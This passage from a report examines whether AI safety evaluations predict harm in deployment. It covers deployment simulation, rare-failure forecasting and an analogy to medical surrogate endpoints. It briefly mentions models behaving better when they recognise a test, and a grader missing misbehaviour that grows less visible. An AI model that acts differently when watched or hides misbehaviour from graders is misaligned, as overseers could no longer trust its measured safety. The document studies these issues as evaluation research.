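| Harassment | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Help with non-violent wrongdoing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Other sexual content | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 13 | 12 | 7 |

The difference between the two tests' scores comes entirely from extremism and violent wrongdoing. On extremism, every model had an unsafe rate of 0.0% on the difficult prompts, so that test gave three ties, which count as wrong. Without extremism, the simulation scores nine out of ten and the difficult prompts score seven.

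The simulation provides little evidence on extremism. Before GPT-5.4, its estimate rose from 0.8 to 1.3 per 100,000, which is about one extra flagged reply if each simulation covered 200,000. Only four of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4, the one release with forecasts made without knowledge of the outcomes. The simulation's forecasts were correct in all four, and those from the difficult prompts were correct in two.

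The 1.5-fold cut-off also depends on the size of the real change, so a developer cannot know before release which cases will meet it. Without the cut-off, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16. If each case is treated as a pair of models, the simulation's 20 agreements and seven disagreements give a Kendall coefficient of about 0.48. On the 14 changes below the cut-off, the simulation was right eight times and the difficult prompts nine times, so neither did much better than chance. Mistakes about these smaller changes usually matter less.

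Getting most categories right does not guarantee the right overall order. Adding up the nine categories in this comparison with equal weights gives the following totals per 100,000 replies (a reply can count in more than one category):

| Release | Simulated, old model → new model | Real, old model → new model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 → GPT-5.1 | 167 → 182 | 195 → 233 |
| GPT-5.1 → GPT-5.2 | 205 → 141 | 233 → 225 |
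| GPT-5.2 → GPT-5.4 | 222 → 208 | 225 → 274 |

The simulation implied that GPT-5.4 would produce slightly less disallowed content than GPT-5.2, but GPT-5.4 produced about 22% more. The simulation predicted the direction of change correctly for seven of the nine categories. The two it got wrong, harassment and sexual content, were the most common and outweighed the other seven. This comparison weights all categories equally, which is arbitrary. Weighting them by severity could either restore the predicted order or make the error larger.

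The ranking can also depend on when the developer measures failure rates. In a typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under a single model than it changed from one model to the next. OpenAI adjusted its models' standing instructions during those weeks, which may explain part of the variation.

### Replacing private conversations with public ones

Outside researchers cannot use ChatGPT's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, in which users talked to much older models in 2023 and 2024. Because the candidate models stayed the same, this also tests how much the results depend on which model the users originally talked to.

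The average error rose from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold, which is a modest increase for conversations two to three years out of date. The effect on rankings looks more serious. WildChat identified the better of two models in 63.9% of comparisons, equivalent to a Kendall coefficient of about 0.28 if there were no ties. (The 0.48 for private conversations covers fewer categories, so the two figures are only roughly comparable.)

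*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) ranked five OpenAI models within each category, once by their failure rate on WildChat and once by their real failure rate. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.57 over 18 categories. A single correlation across only five models would mean little, but an average this high over 18 categories is very unlikely to be due to chance.

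Predictions based on WildChat were least accurate for the six categories of misbehaviour linked to tools and longer tasks, which its short conversations rarely involve. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large for these categories as for the others. That is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6-fold across all the misalignment categories, so a few extreme ratios probably account for most of the 37-fold difference.

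Sheahan and Carroll also ranked models from four companies, using GPT-5.4 to judge their replies to 10,000 WildChat prompts. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in artificial conversations. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.97 despite using very different inputs, but neither measures outcomes in deployment. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both rankings may mostly reflect general quality. They also warn that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI models. Replacing GPT-5.4 with o3 hardly changed the order, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and could share the bias.

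### Failures too rare to sample

OpenAI does not expect the simulation to measure behaviour that occurs less often than about once in 200,000 messages. The simulation would almost certainly miss a failure that occurs once in ten million messages, yet that failure would happen about 100 times in every billion messages.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict such failures by extrapolation. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same question can get a harmless answer thousands of times and then a harmful one. Jones and colleagues estimate this probability, p, for each test question and convert it to a score,

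ψ = −ln(−ln p).

Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, suggests that the score of the worst question in a set of n rises in a straight line with ln n. They fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it. In this invented example, each tenfold increase in n multiplies ln p by two-thirds:

| Number of questions | Harmful-answer probability for the worst question |
|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
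| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | about 1 in 60 |

When extrapolated from 900 questions to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts about dangerous chemical and biological instructions were within a factor of ten of the true value. That accuracy is useful for an early warning, but too coarse to separate two similar models. Forecasts were also used to predict which of two models would write the more effective attack questions on a fixed budget. They were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always naming the more frequent winner. When the true probabilities differed more than a hundredfold, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. All of this assumes that test and deployment questions come from the same distribution.

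Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found that repeating the same requests can reverse a ranking of models. They put 313 harmful requests to several models and counted the requests that got at least one harmful answer. With few attempts per request, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters had a lower count than Qwen2.5-7B. After 1,000 attempts the order had reversed, and after 10,000 Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests and Qwen to 64%.

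If each request is tried k times, the expected number that produce at least one harmful answer is Σ(1 − (1 − p_i)^k), where p_i is the probability of a harmful answer to request i on a single attempt. For small k, this is close to k times the sum of the probabilities, so a few very risky requests can account for most of it. For large k, it approaches the number of requests with any appreciable risk. Which model is better therefore depends on whether users ask once or keep trying.

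Rewording a request can also change which model ranks safest. For one request, about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimated risk was zero for Qwen, 5 in a trillion for Phi-4, and 1.4 in ten million for Llama. Angell and colleagues then had another model write 25 ordinary rewordings. Under the rewording that gave each model its highest risk, Qwen's risk was 14% and the other two models' risks were about 0.15%, so Qwen went from safest to least safe. The original estimates are uncertain because they are so small, but the change is far too large to be an estimation error.

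Multilevel splitting, the method Webb and colleagues used for images, also works on language models. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used it to estimate how often artificial prompts trigger extremely long or repetitive answers. They turn random numbers into prompts using a small language model's vocabulary, and switching to another small model changes the estimates by up to a hundredfold. They describe the results as controlled reference measures, not as rates to expect in deployment.

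In one small comparison of Qwen3.8-27B and a recent Nemotron model, the ranking was steadier than the estimated failure rates. Qwen's estimated rate of repetition fell from 5.0% to 0.09% when the source of the prompts changed, but it was lower than Nemotron's with both sources. For very long answers, Qwen's estimated rate was higher than Nemotron's with both sources.

Models with almost perfect benchmark scores can still differ in how often they make rare errors. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) estimates error rates between 0.01% and 0.1% precisely enough to tell such models apart. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) trains agents so that a few tasks are enough to forecast their worst failures. This could make forecasts more reliable, but it would not necessarily make the agents safer.

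### What a matching rate leaves open

In deployment simulation, the same grader produces both the forecast and the outcome, so comparing the two may not reveal its mistakes. Suppose an old model misbehaves 10 times per 100,000 replies and the grader catches nine. A new model misbehaves 20 times per 100,000, but less visibly, and the grader catches eight. The forecast and the outcome would both show a slight improvement, although misbehaviour had doubled. False alarms also matter, because many of the real rates are below 20 per 100,000. If the grader wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, it would add about 10 per 100,000 to both figures and make them look more alike.

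Models may also behave better when they recognize a test, and the simulation does reduce this source of error. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of the conversations in each group of traditional evaluations.

Tools are harder to simulate, since a coding agent may make hundreds of requests to systems that keep changing. Williams and colleagues had a language model imitate the tools' responses in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. When the imitating model had access to the original session, the code and records of past responses, another model could no longer tell simulated sessions from real ones. Simulated rates of misbehaviour were also close to real ones when GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions. This suggests the simulation is realistic, but it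 doesn't test whether the simulation can forecast how a new model will behave.

New kinds of agent can also fail in ways that earlier tests do not cover. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published a month after the simulation study, described a model for long-running tasks that failed in unexpected ways during limited internal use. Existing pre-release evaluations had not caught these failures, and OpenAI paused access to the model while it built new tests and monitoring.

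OpenAI's researchers also assessed their own company's models, using data that outsiders cannot check. But they registered their hypotheses publicly and reported corrections that weakened their results. One correction fixed a mistyped baseline rate that had made the simulation look better compared with the no-change forecast.

Even a perfect forecast of these rates would not predict harm, because the rates don't measure how severe each failure is or what it leads to. Unsafe advice about suicide and a needless request for confirmation each count as one flagged reply.

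### The evaluation gap

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published four months before the simulation study, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) concluded that tests before release do not reliably predict how AI systems behave in the real world. They call this the evaluation gap. In one medical study they cite, models with strong benchmark scores gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions.

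The medical example is good evidence that a high score does not prove safety. It is weaker evidence about rankings, because the higher-scoring models may still have given fewer unsafe answers. Deployment simulation narrows the gap between predicted and actual failure rates when unrealistic test questions cause it, but a grader that cannot recognize unsafe medical advice would miss that advice both before and after release.

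The report also describes researchers who trained language models to sound warm and empathetic, which made the models 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice. These models scored about the same on benchmarks as more reliable models, so a buyer who relied on the benchmarks would have seen little difference between them. The researchers found the errors by testing the models, so a better-chosen test could find them before release, although Bengio and colleagues infer that some harms surface only in deployment.

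The conditions of use can matter more than the choice of model. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) tested models on 200 radiology questions under different conditions, such as with clean or conflicting evidence. On every safety measure, the condition explained more of the variation than the model family did. The test used multiple-choice questions rather than patients, but the results suggest that a hospital should compare models in the set-up it plans to use.

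## What study would validate the metric?

None of the evidence so far compares the violation probabilities of several networks with the damage those networks did in the same job. Even an exact estimate of a violation probability predicts harm only if networks with lower probabilities do less damage. Similarly, an accurate blood-pressure cuff can show that a drug lowers blood pressure, but finding out whether the drug also prevents strokes takes a study that counts strokes.

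In medical research, a surrogate endpoint is a measurement that stands in for the outcome researchers care about. They use surrogates because deaths and strokes are rare and slow to occur, and they have developed fairly strict tests for when to trust one.

### A surrogate that improved while patients died

Heart-attack survivors who have frequent premature heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. US regulators approved two drugs, encainide and flecainide, because they suppress these beats (Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues, 2000, *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*). A large trial then tested whether suppression saves lives. The researchers first checked that a drug suppressed a patient's premature beats, then randomly assigned the patient to that drug or a placebo. After an average of ten months, 7.7% of patients taking one of the drugs had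 died (56 of 730), compared with 3.0% of those taking a placebo (22 of 725), according to *Preliminary report* (1989).

Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, list three ways in which a surrogate can mislead. Each has a counterpart for networks:

| Problem in medicine | Counterpart for networks |
|---|---|
| The surrogate accompanies the outcome but does not cause it | Better networks have fewer violations and fewer accidents, but removing violations alone prevents no accidents |
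| The disease has several causes, and the surrogate reflects one | Most damage comes from ordinary mistakes on unaltered inputs |
| The treatment has effects outside the disease | Adversarial training reduces violations but lowers clean accuracy |

PRBench's results already show the last problem.

### Prentice's criteria

Prentice (1989) proposed in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* that a measurement should count as a surrogate only if a valid test for a difference between treatments on the true outcome can be made by testing for a difference on the measurement. Buyse and colleagues restate the criteria for checking this as four conditions on the treatment Z, the surrogate S and the true outcome T. In this report, Z is the choice of network, S is its violation probability and T is the harm it does.

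1. Z affects S: the networks have different violation probabilities.
2. Z affects T: the networks do different amounts of harm.
3. S is related to T: networks with lower violation probabilities tend to do less harm.
4. Once S is known, Z gives no further information about T: two networks with the same violation probability do the same harm.

The fourth condition is the hardest to meet. The two obstacle detectors with the same miss rate per frame would fail it, because only one of them kept missing the same obstacles.

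Prentice also stresses that a surrogate is valid only for the treatments being compared. Blood pressure may be a good surrogate for heart disease when comparing blood-pressure drugs, but it is unlikely to work for drugs that lower cholesterol. Similarly, the violation probability might correctly rank networks trained on different amounts of noise but fail once the comparison includes adversarially trained networks.

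The criteria are hard to apply in practice. The second requires a detectable difference in the true outcome, but a researcher who has already detected one has less need for a surrogate. The fourth requires proving that an effect is absent, which no finite study can do.

### Measuring how well a surrogate predicts

Buyse and colleagues therefore replaced the yes-or-no criteria with two measures of association. The individual-level measure shows whether patients with better surrogate results also have better outcomes, after adjusting for treatment. The trial-level measure shows whether, across many trials, treatments with a larger effect on the surrogate also have a larger effect on the outcome.

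Individual-level evidence would show that a network does most harm on the inputs where it has most violations. Wei and colleagues came close to showing this when they used artificial perturbations to help identify the photographs that a network would later misclassify. But someone choosing between networks needs trial-level evidence, which would show that a difference in violation probability between two networks predicts a difference in harm. Individual-level evidence wasn't enough in the case of the heart drugs. Premature beats did identify patients at higher risk, but suppressing the beats with these drugs made patients more likely to die.

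Buyse and colleagues tried their method on two diseases. R² is the share of variation in the outcome that the surrogate accounts for:

| | Ovarian cancer | Age-related eye disease |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | time until the cancer progresses | change in vision after 6 months |
| True outcome | survival time | change in vision after 1 year |
| Individual-level R² | 0.89 | 0.48 |
| Trial-level R² | 0.94 | 0.69 |
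| Conclusion | usable surrogate | unreliable surrogate |

The eye disease result is sobering because the surrogate and the outcome were the same measurement, taken six months apart. A violation probability under artificial noise has much less in common with road injuries.

The ovarian cancer figures also need caution. Four trials were too few for the method, so Buyse and colleagues split the two largest by treatment centre to get 50 units, some with as few as two patients. With so few patients, chance can make a drug look good on both progression and survival, which raises the trial-level R². A model that separates true differences from chance gave a similar value, 0.95, but with a standard error almost six times as large. A study of networks should avoid this problem by estimating violation probabilities on different inputs from those on which it records harm.

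A single trial supplies only one pair of treatment effects, so it cannot show how far a prediction for the next trial might miss. Comparing two networks in one deployment has the same limitation. With many comparisons of a new network A and the network B that it replaces, an analyst could fit

ln(H_A/H_B) = a + b · ln(I_A/I_B) + error.

Here H is harm and I is the violation probability. For a useful metric, b would be positive, a would be close to zero and the errors would be small. There is no reason to expect b to equal 1. Weir and Taylor cite a comparison of 185 trials in which effects on surrogates were on average 28% to 48% larger than effects on outcomes that matter to patients.

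The fitted line also gives what medical statisticians call the surrogate threshold effect, the smallest improvement in the surrogate that reliably predicts an improvement in the outcome. Suppose a is zero, b is 0.5 and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.35. A 95% prediction interval then excludes equal harm only if 0.5 · ln(I_B/I_A) is greater than 1.96 × 0.35, which means the violation probabilities must differ by a factor of about four. A buyer could treat networks that differ by less than that as tied.

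Germany's agency for assessing medical treatments considers a surrogate highly reliable if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its correlation with the outcome is at least 0.85. By the usual approximation, meeting this standard would require an observed correlation of about 0.99 in a study of five networks, or about 0.94 in a study of 20. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) cites a review of cancer trials in which 52% of the surrogates had a correlation of 0.7 or less with survival, and only 23% reached 0.85.

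### A study for networks

The following design would provide trial-level evidence.

1. **Choose the networks.** Take several that could all do the same job, including some that the violation probability and clean accuracy rank in opposite orders. If the two scores agree on every pair, the study cannot show which of them predicts harm.
2. **Fix the rankings in advance.** Publish the property, the input models, the resulting rankings and the rule for ties before anyone sees data on harm.
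3. **Assign uses at random.** For each trip, patient or shift, let chance decide which network is in charge.
4. **Record harm independently.** Use injuries, insurance claims or repair costs, assessed by people who don't know which network was running.
5. **Compare with simple rivals.** Check whether the violation probability predicts harm better than clean accuracy or accuracy on a sample of real inputs.
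6. **Repeat at other sites.** One site might suit a particular network by accident.

Fixing the rankings in advance matters because the analyst can choose from many input models. A random ranking of five networks has a 1 in 120 chance of matching the harm ranking exactly. If the analyst tries ten unrelated rankings, the chance that at least one matches is about 8%. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) recommends the same precaution for safety tests of language models.

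Random assignment removes differences in operating conditions. Waymo (2023), which runs driverless taxis, notes that a fair comparison of self-driving systems must account for road types, traffic, weather and hours of operation. An analyst can adjust for those conditions, but random assignment also balances conditions that nobody recorded. OpenAI's deployment simulation had registered forecasts and real outcomes, but it lacked random assignment and counted flagged replies instead of damage.

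The clearest evidence against the metric would be a network that has a lower violation probability than another under every registered input model but reliably does more harm. Another piece of evidence against it would be that harm followed clean accuracy wherever clean accuracy and violation probability ranked networks differently, even if violation probability and harm were highly correlated overall. A study with too few failures to separate the networks would be inconclusive.

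Before running such a study, researchers could check whether the score measures one thing. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) did this in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* for HELM Safety, a collection of safety tests for language models, using methods that psychologists developed for exams. Three of the four datasets about refusing harmful requests barely distinguished the 81 models, because almost every model passed almost every item. On the fourth, HarmBench, Stewart and colleagues hid a fifth of the results and tried to predict them from the rest. Their predictions were clearly better when they scored each model on three abilities instead of one. The three abilities covered direct requests, requests set in a longer context, and requests for copyrighted text.

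Stewart and colleagues acknowledge that a mixed score can still rank overall safety, so their result does not show that HarmBench fails to predict harm. But two models with equal scores may be dangerous in different ways. Two networks with the same violation probability, averaged over noise, blur and changes of lighting, could also fail in different ways, since Laugros and colleagues found that resistance to one category of corruption barely predicts resistance to another. The analysis needs only a table of which networks pass which items. If it reveals several abilities, researchers should register a separate ranking for each.

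### How many uses, and how many networks?

Suppose two networks cause h₁ and h₂ harmful failures per use. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the two-sided 5% level, each network needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (h₁ + h₂)/(h₁ − h₂)²

uses. For rates of one and two in a million, this gives 23.5 million. An exact test needs slightly more, about 25 million uses of each network, which would produce about 25 failures by one and 50 by the other. Kaur's figure for comparing rates of 1% and 0.5% is 4,670 prompts per model, and scaling it to rates 5,000 times lower gives nearly the same answer.

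Smaller differences take many more uses to detect. Telling 1.0 from 1.2 failures per million takes about 430 million uses of each network. These figures also depend on every failure doing the same damage. If the standard deviation of the damage is three times its average, comparing total damage takes about ten times as many uses. If each network runs for 25 uses at a time and the outcomes within each set of 25 have a correlation of 0.1, the study needs 3.4 times as many uses.

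The study also needs enough networks. With only five, agreement between the two rankings is significant at the 5% level only if it is perfect. Five networks can be ranked in 120 ways, so the probability of perfect agreement by chance is 1/120, or 2/120 (1.7%) in a two-sided test, which also counts perfect disagreement. Swapping one pair of neighbours lowers the Spearman correlation to 0.9. Five of the 120 orders have a correlation at least that high, so the two-sided probability rises to 10/120 (8.3%).

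Even a perfect metric could fail that test by chance. If the true rates were 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 per million and each network handled 25 million uses, at least one pair of neighbouring networks would appear in the wrong order about 9% of the time. With six networks, the metric could still pass if two separate pairs of neighbours were swapped. If the true correlation were 0.6, detecting it with 80% power would take about 20 networks, even if the study measured the harm from each one exactly.

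A long run without failures would be hard to use in place of counting failures when failure rates are very low. Kaur calculates how strongly such a run favours a lower failure rate over a higher one. After 520 prompts with no failures, the evidence favours a rate of 0.5% over 1% by about 14 to 1, but 0.05% over 0.1% by only 1.3 to 1. By the same formula, favouring one failure per million uses over two by 10 to 1 would take 2.3 million uses without a failure, and even the safer network would have only a one in ten chance of going that long without one.

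Kaur also distinguishes approving one model from comparing two. A model with a true failure rate of 1% has less than a 5% chance of getting through 299 prompts without a failure, so approval needs far fewer prompts than the 4,670 per model needed for the comparison above. A test without failures, however long, puts an upper bound on the failure rate only for inputs like those tested.

### Could driving supply the data?

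The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016). In the United States, about 1.09 people die per 100 million miles driven. Self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, which the same fleet would cover in about 400 years.

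Comparing two networks by deaths is similarly hard. If one had the human death rate and the other had half that rate, each would need about 4.3 billion miles of driving to show the difference.

A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* objects that Kalra and Paddock ignore everything known about a car except its mileage, although developers build up confidence in its safety before it goes on the road. The objection is fair for deciding whether to deploy a car. But a validation study cannot use the violation probability as earlier evidence, because the study is meant to test its value as evidence.

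Injuries are common enough that the study looks possible. Waymo's analysis covers more than 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas through June 2026. Its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82%. That implies about 185 crashes, or 0.7 per million miles, compared with 3.8 for the human benchmark. Distinguishing a rate of 0.7 from 1.4 would take about 35 million miles per network, or 175 million for five networks. Quartz (2026) reports that the fleet had driven more than 220 million miles through March, so the fleet was adding about 50 million a quarter and could cover 175 million in less than a year.

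Suitable networks are hard to find. If each of the five had twice the crash rate of the one before, the worst two would be more dangerous than the human benchmark. If all five instead had between 0.7 and 1.4 crashes per million miles, each about 19% above the last, telling each from its neighbour would take roughly 3 billion miles in total, about 15 years of driving at that pace. There is far less data on crashes that cause serious injury. Waymo counts 55 fewer than the human benchmark, a 95% reduction, which leaves only about three.

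Waymo's record is strong evidence that its cars crash less often than people do on the roads where they operate. It provides no evidence about the violation probability, because it compares one fleet with human drivers, not networks with one another. Public data don't allow a comparison between companies either. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group funded by insurers, examined 736 crashes of self-driving cars but could not calculate crash rates for Waymo's competitors, because only Waymo's mileage was available (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*).

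### Near misses and safeguards

Near misses, such as emergency braking or passing too close to a cyclist, happen more often than injuries. If near misses were 100 times as common as harmful failures and also differed twofold between the networks, the study would need 250,000 uses of each network instead of 25 million.

But near misses are a surrogate for injuries. A cautious network that brakes hard whenever it is unsure may have many near misses and few crashes. Researchers also cannot assume that violation probability predicts injuries because it predicts near misses and near misses predict injuries. If both of those correlations are 0.7, the correlation between violation probability and injuries can be anything from −0.02 to 1. Near misses are most useful for finding problems early, and the study should still record injuries for as many networks as it can.

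Safeguards make injuries even rarer. Kalra and Paddock note that test cars almost always carry a trained operator ready to take over. If operators prevent 99% of the harm from both networks, rates of one and two per million become one and two per hundred million, and the study needs 100 times as many uses. The networks might then look equally safe, even though they would differ a lot without an operator.

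If the safeguard will stay in deployment, the small remaining difference is the true difference in harm, and the choice of network matters little. If the operator will later leave the car, the study should also record every intervention and estimate what would have happened without it. Testing a network with a known fault on a closed track or in a simulator would also show whether the study's records can reveal a difference. Kaur recommends a similar check for tests of language models.

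### Is it ethical to deploy a network thought to be worse?

Random assignment gives some people the network that turns out to be more dangerous. Medical researchers generally accept this only when experts are unsure which treatment is better. For networks, a reasonable minimum is that each one already meets the safety standard for deployment and is expected to do no more harm than what it replaces. The study would also need a rule for when to stop early, as the heart-drug researchers did when deaths rose. Pedestrians, unlike passengers, cannot consent to take part, which is a reason to set a stricter standard for cars than for a drug that affects only the person taking it.

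This requirement makes differences in harm harder to detect. Networks that experts consider about equally safe will usually have similar harm rates, and the closer two rates are, the more uses it takes to tell them apart.

Developers could reduce the ethical problem by randomizing updates they already plan to release. If half the fleet, chosen at random, receives the new network a month before the rest, everyone still gets a network the company would have deployed anyway. Developers could also run a second network silently on the same inputs while the first stays in control. This is safe and shows which network makes more errors, but it cannot show the consequences of those errors because the second network's decisions are never carried out.

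The easiest place to start is a job where failures are frequent and cost only money, such as sorting parcels. Distinguishing a rate of one costly failure per thousand uses from a rate of two takes about 25,000 uses of each network, so a company could compare 20 networks with half a million parcels and repeat the study at several warehouses. By Prentice's reasoning, showing that the metric predicts costly failures in parcel sorting would not validate it for cars. A negative result would be more informative, because parcel sorting is a simpler setting in which a lower violation probability ought to mean fewer costly mistakes.
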